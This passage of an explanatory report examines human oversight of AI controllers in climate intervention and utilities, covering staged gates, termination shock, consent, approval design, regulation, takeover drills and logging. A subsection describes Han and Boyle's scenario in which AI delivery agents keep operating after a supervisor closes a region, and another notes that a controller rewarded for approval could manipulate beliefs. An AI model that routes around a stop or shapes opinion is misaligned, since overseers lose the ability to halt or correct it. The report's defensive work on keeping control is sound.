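Starting more slowly reduces the exposure at the moment of detection only a little, and takes much longer.

These times are optimistic for three reasons. After 11 years, the test has only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a real trend, and reaching an 80% chance takes 14 years. Warm years also tend to follow warm years. If the correlation between neighbouring years is 0.5, the 11 years become roughly 16, and the masked warming reaches 0.3 °C. Finally, the calculation assumes that people know how much the planet would have warmed without the programme, but in practice that figure comes from models too.

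Changes in regional rainfall take much longer to detect. If a region loses 0.2% of its rainfall each year and normal variation is 10%, the same test takes about 50 years, by which time the region has lost a tenth of its rain.

Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, tested how soon a computer program could identify which of five injection strategies was in use from yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice. It took 8 to 14 years, and accuracy peaked at 87%, compared with 20% for guessing. With global temperature alone, the program never did reliably better than chance, because a controller was holding global temperature at the same target under every strategy. Monitoring only the measure that a controller keeps steady therefore gives little information about what else the controller is doing.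 The study used three runs per strategy from a single climate model, and a program trained on that model might do worse on the real climate.

Waxman and colleagues accept that harmless experiments can't show how the climate will respond, so they propose using the early stages to test control over sunlight. Satellites should be able to measure a change of about 0.1% in the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere, roughly a tenth of the change needed to offset all warming since 1850. Before the change is that large, instruments in the stratosphere could measure the particles, and those measurements could be used to estimate the dimming to within about 10%. Operators could therefore use an early gate to check that a programme dims sunlight by the intended amount and in the intended places, years before anyone can check its effect on rainfall.

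### Is a smaller test possible?

Scientists have disagreed since at least 2010 about whether dimming sunlight with aerosols can be tested without full-scale use. That year, Robock, Bunzl and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* that it cannot. Droplets grow differently when new gas enters an existing cloud of aerosol, and such a cloud can't be confined to one place. Natural variation would also hide the climate's response unless the dimming was strong and lasted a decade, and dimming on that scale could disrupt food production.

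MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues replied in *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011) that a test could stay below full scale if people accepted a longer wait or a less precise answer. Varying the dimming in a regular pattern makes the response easier to separate from natural variation. For example, if half the years in a test are 0.1 °C cooler than the rest and the yearly noise is again 0.1 °C, the difference reaches two standard errors after 16 years. The programme never masks more than 0.1 °C of warming, half as much as the steady increase above.

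The arithmetic partly supports both arguments. A test can be much smaller than a full programme, but it still takes more than a decade and affects everyone. A short cycle of dimming also reveals little about slow parts of the climate, such as the deep ocean and ice sheets, which may matter most in a century-long programme.

### Termination shock

Stopping the flights is easy, and the aerosol soon disappears. Waxman and colleagues want its effect to fall to about a third within a year of a halt and to almost nothing within five years. But greenhouse gases remain, so the warming that the aerosol was masking returns within years, which researchers call termination shock.

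If the programme stops, the size of the rebound depends on how much warming it was masking. Suppose 60% of the masked warming returns in the first decade, on top of 0.2 °C of ordinary warming. The planet would warm by 0.8 °C in that decade, four times the ordinary rate, if the programme was masking 1 °C, and by 0.32 °C if it was masking 0.2 °C.

In simulations, suddenly stopping a large programme to dim sunlight has severe effects. Matthews and Caldeira found in 2007 that a sudden failure could cause warming at up to 20 times the rate at the time. In 2013, Jones and colleagues compared 11 models in which dimming had offset 50 years of rapidly rising carbon dioxide. All the models warmed quickly when the dimming stopped, especially over land and near the poles, but their projections of where rainfall would change differed. Trisos and colleagues estimated in 2018 that, after a sudden stop,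 species would have to move at a global median of more than 10 kilometres a year to stay at the same temperature.

Parker and Irvine objected in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that such studies show how bad a sudden stop would be but not how likely it is. The aerosol lasts long enough that there would be some months to resume flights before much warming returned. They argued that a few powerful countries with spare aircraft could keep a programme going through most attacks, disasters and political disputes, though not the most extreme catastrophes, and would have a strong reason to do so.

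Critics regard that exception as the main danger. Tang and Kemp argued in 2021 that a nuclear war or a severe pandemic could end the flights when people were least able to cope with rapid warming. The spare aircraft also have to stay ready for as long as the programme runs, which could be longer than most governments or treaties have lasted. Parker and Irvine make a good case that an accidental stop is avoidable in ordinary times, but avoiding one depends on political conditions that an engineer can't build into the controller.

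A planned phase-out avoids the shock of a sudden stop if it is slow enough. Removing 1 °C of masking over 50 years adds 0.2 °C of warming a decade, which doubles the ordinary rate unless emissions have fallen by then. Waxman and colleagues ask for a system that can phase down over "years to a decade". That would be gentle for a programme masking 0.2 °C, but phasing out 1 °C of masking in ten years would bring back at least 0.3 °C, compared with 0.6 °C in the first decade after a sudden stop, and the planet would warm at more than twice the ordinary rate.

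An impact budget could keep the phase-out manageable:

maximum masked warming = acceptable extra warming per year × years allowed for the phase-out

At 0.02 °C a year for ten years, the limit is 0.2 °C. A programme that adds 0.02 °C a year would reach it about when the trend test first has a 50% chance of success, so the limit is a natural point for a gate. The usual feedback algorithm has no such limit. If emissions continue, it injects more every year to hold the same temperature, and the hidden warming grows without anyone deciding to allow it.

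The fallback also has to differ from an ordinary shutdown. If engineers switch off an AI controller for aerosol injection, the aircraft should keep following the last approved schedule while people decide what to do, because grounding them would start the warming that the aerosols had been preventing.

### What a late start costs

Collecting evidence for 10 to 22 years has a downside, and option value counts only if the delay doesn't cause a worse loss. Brody and colleagues compared programmes starting in 2035 and 2045 with the same temperature target, about 1.37 °C above pre-industrial levels. They ran the 2045 start at a slightly lower target than intended, so they estimated the matching 2035 start by combining two other sets of simulations.

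The late start needed about 20% more sulphur dioxide, even after the two temperatures had converged, because the oceans had stored extra heat during the delay. Otherwise the two climates were similar from 2055 to 2069. Rainfall differed in few places, and Arctic summer sea ice recovered equally well.

Some losses were permanent. Thawing permafrost released at least 450 million tonnes of carbon, equal to about two weeks of current global carbon dioxide emissions, and that carbon did not return to the soil when the ground froze again. Antarctic ice that melted during the delay would not return either. But waiting helped the ozone layer, which is slowly recovering from older pollution. In both cases, Antarctic ozone fell to where it had been ten years before the start, so its lowest level was higher when the start was later.

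In this model, a ten-year delay does fairly little harm. That supports finishing the early phases before deciding, but it is only one model, and Brody and colleagues warn that it may not represent tipping points properly. A longer delay could be much worse. When Pflüger and colleagues simulated a delay of several decades with high emissions, the cooling that followed failed to restore the Atlantic current that helps keep Europe mild.

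### What a temperature target leaves out

A controller can meet all three temperature targets while other things go wrong that its algorithm does not count as errors. In both of Brody and colleagues' programmes, global rainfall fell below its earlier level and the recovery of Antarctic ozone was delayed by about 20 years. The planet also kept absorbing more energy than it lost, so the deep ocean kept warming, as did the water next to part of West Antarctica's ice.

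Dubey and colleagues showed how much the choice of target matters by running their program once with the average land temperature as the target and once with the full pattern of land temperatures. Both runs removed about the same share of the average warming. Targeting the average put most of the cooling near the equator and dried out the tropics, while targeting the full pattern restored rainfall fairly well, although rainfall was not part of the target. When the program could cool only three bands, it still removed about three-quarters of the land warming, but rainfall was no closer to normal than without any intervention.

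Adding rainfall to the targets helps only to a limited extent. Four injection rates can hold at most four independent measures at chosen values, and far more than four regions have an interest in the result. Lazard (2026) adds in *Planetary Power* that models differ on whether rainfall would increase or decrease in some regions. A designer can't write a reliable penalty for a region's losses if models predict opposite changes in its rainfall.

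The reward also determines who bears the losses. If one strategy leaves three regions with harms of 1, 1 and 7, and another leaves each with 4, a controller that minimises average harm chooses the first. One that minimises the worst harm, as Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggested, chooses the second. People in the third region would want a say in that choice. Using a different baseline doesn't remove the need to choose, since countries may also disagree about which past climate to restore.

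### Consent as a condition for each gate

Consent to a climate intervention has to come from people with the authority to give it, not from the AI controller. Scientists can measure particle sizes and estimate rainfall, but they can't measure whether the people affected have agreed. An AI could predict from surveys how many would approve, but that prediction wouldn't give anyone the right to go ahead. Rewarding the controller for public approval would be worse, because it could then gain by influencing what people believe.

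No such authority exists for the global climate. ARIA, a UK government research agency that funds work on climate cooling, says in *Who decides?* (2026) that there is no agreement on who would decide whether to use it, who would control it or on what terms. In two studies the agency funded, strategic rivalry and national sovereignty tended to drive negotiations more than climate concerns did, and scientific experts were often overlooked. Lazard notes that countries have twice proposed resolutions on sunlight reflection at the UN Environment Assembly, which adopted neither.

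Some critics oppose any deployment, however carefully staged. Hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which calls for an end to public funding of research in the field, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Supporters argue that no fair system of global control is possible under present politics, and that the prospect of cheap cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions. If they are right about control, a roadmap with good scientific gates could do harm by making deployment look like the natural end of a research programme.

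Their case is stronger because evidence would arrive slowly. If a farmer's crops failed in the programme's third year, neither the farmer nor a court could find out whether the aerosol was responsible. People would be agreeing to a risk whose effects on them might not be proven for decades.

Supporters of research reply that warming also harms people who never agreed to it, often in countries that emitted little. Requiring every government's consent would let one country block relief that many others wanted. Gruener argues that the method can be neither dismissed nor embraced casually, and that the roadmap will have succeeded if it shows the idea is bad. This is a reasonable defence of Phases 0 and 1, which have almost no physical effect. It is weaker for Phase 2, which uses near-deployment equipment, and it doesn't settle who could authorise Phase 3.

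Whoever gives consent must also be able to withdraw it. If an AI's authority to run a waterworks expires because no one renews it, control can simply return to the old system. If its authority to run a cooling programme expires, the programme should be phased out at a rate that people and ecosystems can withstand, under a plan the parties have agreed and funded in advance.

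## Who approves, who can stop it, and how to keep manual control possible

The right to switch off an AI controller is of little use if people can't act in time or can't run the equipment themselves afterwards. The time available also determines what kind of approval makes sense.

### Matching approval to the time available

| Time scale | What people approve | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
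| Harm can become unpreventable within seconds | Limits and emergency plans, in advance | Engineers and the operating company | Voltage control on a grid |
| People have minutes or hours | Each significant action | The operator on shift | A large change in a chlorine dose |
| The commitment lasts for years | The commitment itself, with an expiry date | Owners, regulators and the people affected | Scrapping the old control system |

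Approving individual actions works only if the plant can wait for an answer and the operator has time to check each request properly. An operator who can spend 20 minutes of each hour on approvals and needs 4 minutes per request can handle at most 5 requests an hour. If the AI makes 40 adjustments an hour, the designer could let it make the 36 smallest without approval, within fixed limits, and send the other 4 to the operator.

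The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. If the action goes ahead automatically after five minutes, a busy operator will approve actions without seeing them. It is usually safer to let the request lapse and apply the fallback rule.

When requests need an answer in seconds, people cannot review each one, but they can agree on limits beforehand and take months to study them. Emerald AI, whose software coordinates cuts in data centres' power use when the grid is under strain, described this approach to the trade publication Utility Dive. The utility sets the maximum size of a cut, the minimum notice, how often cuts may happen and how long they may last. The data centre sets floors that protect its critical work. If the limits were 20 megawatts, two cuts a week and two hours per cut, the data centre could lose at most 80 megawatt-hours a week.

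Control-room operators shouldn't be the ones to approve commitments that last for years. An operator can judge tonight's chlorine dose, but dismissing the staff who know how to set it by hand affects the plant long afterward, and customers bear much of the risk.

### Why a nominal approval step fails

An approval step can become a formality if people approve almost everything. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Doctors face a similar problem at a slower pace. In a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, they overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about drug safety.

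Many of those overrides were probably correct, because warnings about rare dangers are mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an AI's recommendations is dangerous, and a checking program flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. The program flags about 51 of every 1,000 recommendations, and about one of those 51 is dangerous. An operator who has found nothing wrong with the first 30 flagged recommendations is likely to check the next one less carefully.

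People also check less when a machine is checking for them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of events. Those with a very reliable aid caught 59% of the events that the aid missed. They followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Professional operators have more training, but they spend years with a system that is nearly always right.

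Showing operators the AI's reasons may not help them judge its proposed action. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. CISA and its partners say it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology. Operators would do better with evidence that doesn't come from the AI, such as the latest readings and a separate simulator's forecast of what the action will do.

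A plant can measure how often its approval step catches bad recommendations. Airports test security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Engineers could similarly mix known bad recommendations into the real ones and block the equipment from carrying them out. If operators reject 12 out of 20, the step catches roughly 60% of such errors, and the safety analysis shouldn't assume more. The six months of advice at ENEOS Materials would have been a good time for such a test.

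### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners, issued on 3 December 2025, holds people responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use. It asks owners to define the responsibilities of the plant, the AI developer and the equipment supplier, partly to avoid confusion after an accident. Where AI acts directly on equipment, it warns that problems can escalate before operators notice. It therefore recommends safety thresholds and independent sensors that call for human intervention at predefined points.

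Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output may get before the plant returns to non-AI control, and include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency procedures. Testing should start on equipment built for the purpose, then move to realistic set-ups that include real hardware, and only then to the live plant. To protect manual skills, staff should practise checking the AI against other evidence, including vibration, voltage readings and their own senses.

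When contracting with suppliers, the guidance adds, owners should ask whether a product can run without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, and should keep control over switching AI features off. Large companies can insist on such terms, but Stewart and colleagues point out that smaller utilities often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed. They add that these utilities adopt some new technology faster because regulators watch them less closely.

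The guidance states that it imposes no requirements, so owners are free to ignore its recommendations. It also acknowledges that international AI standards are mostly suited to office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

### Binding rules and their gaps

In the United States, few binding rules deal specifically with AI in utilities. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability standards for the grid, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, but it is only advisory. One of NERC's standards, a more useful model, requires major grid operators to have a backup for their control centre that they can bring into full use within two hours. Every year, they must test the backup by running on it for at least two hours, and record how long the move took. However, the standard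 only addresses the loss of a control centre, so an operator could pass the test with the same AI running at both sites.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Its order requires a complete inventory of AI uses and disclosure of the policies that govern them, according to Utility Dive. The commission will compare those policies with accepted frameworks for governing AI. Utilities must also report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), which describes the move as one of the first of its kind in the country.

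The order covers any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, including demand forecasts as well as controllers. This breadth is sensible because the commission found that the actual extent of AI use "remains unclear". But these duties only require disclosure. They don't limit what an AI may control or require a utility to show that it can run without one.

Other states are at an earlier stage. In Arizona, a commissioner has opened a formal inquiry and asked electric, gas and larger water companies to take part (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry*, 2026). In October, the Connecticut attorney general's office petitioned the state regulator to review utilities' use of AI, according to Roman's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

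The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can override them and stop them in a safe state. The systems must also keep automatic logs, which the companies using them must store for at least six months.

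These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, amended the Act to delay them until 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a city's waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A private utility could therefore avoid the rules for years by installing a controller before the deadline and avoiding substantial changes to it, even changes that would make it safer.

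It is also unclear which controllers the Act covers. Under the amended definition, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and systems used only for optimisation or efficiency don't count. But Orrick adds that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. A program that sets chlorine doses to save chemicals seems to fit both descriptions. The Act's preamble also describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. On that reading, an AI that monitors for abnormal pressure could be high-risk while the AI that runs the pumps is not.

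The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) may clarify this, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's reading of the drafts, calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

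| Document | Legal force | Main demand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance, 2025 | Advice | Human responsibility, staged tests, a way back to non-AI control | Owners can ignore it |
| NERC white paper | Advice | Care in using AI in grid control rooms | Grid operators can ignore it |
| NERC standard on backup control | Binding on major grid operators | A timed test every year | Covers loss of the control centre, not of the AI |
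| New York order, 2026 | Binding on the state's regulated utilities | An inventory, policies and regular reports | No limit on what AI may control |
| EU AI Act | Binding on high-risk infrastructure AI from 2 December 2027 | Human oversight, a safe stop and logs | May miss controllers sold for efficiency; exempts many older systems |

None of these documents sets a maximum time for people to take over from an AI controller. A regulator could address this by adapting NERC's test of backup control. Once a year, the operator would switch the AI off, time the handover, and run without it for a fixed period.

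### How dependence builds

A plant can come to depend on its AI without anyone deciding that it should. Each change may be small and easy to reverse when someone makes it. In this invented example, the changes add up over four years at a waterworks.

| Year | Change | Time for a safe takeover | Time until the process leaves its safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI goes live, and operators still practise every week | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
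| 1 | Manual practice becomes rare | 7 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 2 | The night crew falls from three people to two | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 3 | Engineers run the tanks fuller because the AI controls them so precisely | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 4 | A neighbouring works begins to rely on the AI's forecasts, and changes its own pumping when they stop | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |

No single step caused the failure. In year 3 staff could still run the works by hand, though only just, and the change in year 4 was at another site. Reversing the steps would take much longer than any one of them did. Engineers can lower the tanks in an afternoon, but it may take a year to hire and train an operator.

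Evidence from aviation suggests that people who rely on automation keep their manual skills longer than their ability to work out what is happening. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had mostly held up, but many had trouble tracking the plane's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Control-room operators may similarly remember how to move a valve but take longer to work out which valve to move.

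Skill may also fade quickly. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the colon. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall.

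Stewart and colleagues warn that growing use of AI could also condition people not to understand the grid that the AI itself depends on.

#### When the switch works but no longer stops anything

*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes a related problem in groups of AI agents. In its example, some agents plan delivery routes, some check them, and some send out vehicles. A supervisor can close a region by withholding new routes to it. As the agents gain experience, the checkers keep old routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. The next time the supervisor closes the region, deliveries there continue on stored routes. Every agent stays within its permissions, and ordinary performance data show only that deliveries have become faster.

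They define the interventions that still work as the set

F = {J : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u}

Here J is an intervention that an authorised supervisor can make, Risk(J) is the worst-case chance that the forbidden effect still happens, and Service(J) is how much useful work continues. The supervisor chooses the highest acceptable risk, ε, and the lowest acceptable service, u. People keep control of a growing system if F always contains at least one intervention.

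The definition also applies to the waterworks. Suppose the owner accepts at most a 1% risk of unsafe water during a switch to manual control and wants to supply at least 90% of demand. In year 0, manual control carries a 0.3% risk and supplies 97%, so it belongs in F. By year 4, the risk has risen to 6%, so the result of using the off-switch is no longer acceptable, even though the switch works as well as before. Closing the works completely would meet the risk limit but supply no water, so F is empty unless the owner has prepared another option.

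Han and Boyle recommend a control handoff, which means testing a replacement before the old form of control stops working. In their example, the replacement is a gate that lets a vehicle leave only if it has current permission for its region, wherever its route came from. In the waterworks, the owner would install and test an automatic fallback controller before reducing the night crew. For a group of AI agents running pumps, the best place for a gate is the equipment that passes commands to the motors. Blocking the agents' forecasts would be a weaker control because the agents might learn to work without them.

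The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, so nobody has shown how often AI agents would get around a restriction in this way. Even without AI agents, though, staff cuts and thinner margins can make a control that still works lose its effect, and this can happen with a single, unchanging model.

### A takeover drill

A timed drill would show that the crew at the waterworks can't take over from the AI quickly enough. Suppose an instructor disables the AI in a training simulator during a night shift. The crew takes 2 minutes to notice, 4 to work out the state of the plant, 3 to switch the equipment to manual, and 3 to steady the process. The total is 12 minutes, but the process leaves its safe range after 8, while the crew is still switching equipment. The plant therefore has no manual fallback in practice, even though its emergency plan includes manual control.

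Speeding up the takeover might not be enough. A clearer display could cut the second step to 2 minutes and remote switches could cut the third to 1, for a total of 8 minutes. That leaves no margin for a crew that is tired or dealing with another fault. The owner could instead leave more spare height in the tank. If the level drifts by 10 centimetres a minute, 8 minutes requires 0.8 metres of spare height, and 18 minutes, which is 1.5 times the original takeover time, requires 1.8 metres.

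An automatic fallback controller is often better. If it takes over in seconds and can hold the plant steady for 30 minutes, the crew has time to understand the situation. The owner then has to test the fallback controller in drills as well, and the AI should return to the narrower limits of year 0 until the controller passes.

The clock for a manual-control drill should start when the fault begins, because a crew that hears an announcement doesn't have to notice the fault themselves. It should stop when the process is steady, which can be long after the crew takes control. In a driving simulator study published by Merat and colleagues in 2014, drivers who took over from an automated car needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

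A few successful drills are also weak evidence that the crew will reliably be in time. If a plant runs 12 drills and the crew is in time for all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 successes in a row. Most drills will therefore have to take place in a simulator, with occasional live ones to check that the simulator is realistic. The drills should include the smallest permitted crew and the worst hour of the week.

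### Procedures that keep the way back open

Running the plant manually at regular intervals keeps operators in practice and may also make them better at supervising the AI. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people watched an automated engine monitor while doing other tasks, and most missed many of its failures. After they had done the monitoring themselves for 10 minutes, they caught significantly more failures when the automation resumed. Manual sessions should begin on quiet days, with the AI ready to take over again, and later include more difficult conditions.

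The old controller must also be kept ready for use. Engineers should feed it live readings to see what it would do, update it whenever the plant changes, and keep spare parts. Its supplier or the AI's supplier may go out of business, a problem that Stewart and colleagues note in other digital projects. Physical controls are also worth keeping. In December 2015, attackers used the control software of Ukrainian power companies to cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring supply within about six hours.

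A staffing floor is the smallest crew that has passed the takeover drill. The owner shouldn't go below it to save money, and if illness leaves a shift short, the AI's limits should tighten until a replacement arrives. One emergency team shouldn't cover several plants that run the same model, since their controllers could fail at the same time.

#### Logs that let people reconstruct a decision

The expert who told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct an AI's actions was describing a problem that engineers can largely solve. For each decision, the log should contain:

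- the time, the model's version and the exact readings it received
- its recommendation, and any change that a limit or safety filter made to it
- the command that reached the equipment, and the result
- who approved it, what that person saw and how long they had it on screen

CISA and its partners also want the AI to have its own identity in the log. If it works through an operator's account, investigators can't tell the person's actions from the machine's.

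Lack of storage is seldom a good reason to discard logs. A controller that makes a decision every minute from 500 readings, at 8 bytes each, produces about 2 gigabytes of data a year. The six months of retention required in the EU may be too short for slow harms such as pipe corrosion. To test the log, someone who wasn't on shift can pick a past decision each month and try to reconstruct it, including by running the same version of the model on the same readings. This shows which readings the AI used and what it did. Its reasons may remain partly unknown, but engineers can change one reading at a time to see which ones alter the output.

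A log records what has already happened. Han and Boyle propose a "revocability record" to check before each update. For every way of restricting the system, the record lists the effect that the restriction blocks, the assumptions and evidence behind it, the service it must preserve, and the events that call for a new check. For the waterworks, one entry could say that manual control depends on having three people on the night shift and 20 minutes of margin. The staff cut in year 2 would then have triggered a drill.

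#### Who may stop the AI, and who may restart it

Any operator on shift should be able to stop the AI without asking permission. Restarting it should take new evidence and a second person's approval. Han and Boyle suggest separating the two rights this way because evidence too weak to justify a restart can still justify a narrow emergency stop. They add that the people who gain from an update may not bear its risks, so permission to make a system faster shouldn't include permission to weaken the means of stopping it.

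### The costs, and the danger of a hasty switch-off

Practicing manual control costs much less than adding an operator. If five crews each run a plant by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, the AI is off for about 5.5% of the time. K-water's reported savings of $6.8 million a year average about $158,000 for each of its 43 plants, so a plant would lose less than $9,000 in savings a year. Keeping one extra operator on duty around the clock takes about five people. At $60,000 each, they would cost $300,000 a year, nearly twice what the AI saves per plant.

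At such a plant, the AI saves money only if the owner can safely run with fewer people. A proposal that counts lower staffing costs as a benefit should therefore include the cost of an automatic fallback that has passed its drills. Wider margins also have drawbacks, such as less water in storage or more energy for pumping. Once the fallback and margins are taken into account, some owners will find that the AI isn't worth having.

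Switching off an AI controller carries its own risk. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The sensors recovered within a minute, but the surprised crew had put the plane into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. A plant's operators could make a similar mistake if an AI that had been compensating for a developing fault suddenly handed them control.

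Switching back to the old controller can also disturb the equipment. Suppose the AI is holding a valve 62% open, and the old controller is still set to 40% from its last use. If the old controller takes over directly, the valve jumps to 40%. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, in which the old controller continuously tracks the current setting while on standby and starts from there when it takes over.

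Operators therefore need more than one way to stop the AI. If they have mild doubts, they can freeze its limits so that it can't make large changes while someone investigates. If its behaviour looks wrong, they can hand over to the fallback controller. Immediate shutdown is for when continuing to run is more dangerous than stopping, and the interlocks should usually have acted by then. Drills have to include choosing between these options, because an operator who has practised only the full shutdown may use it for a small problem or hesitate to intervene at all.
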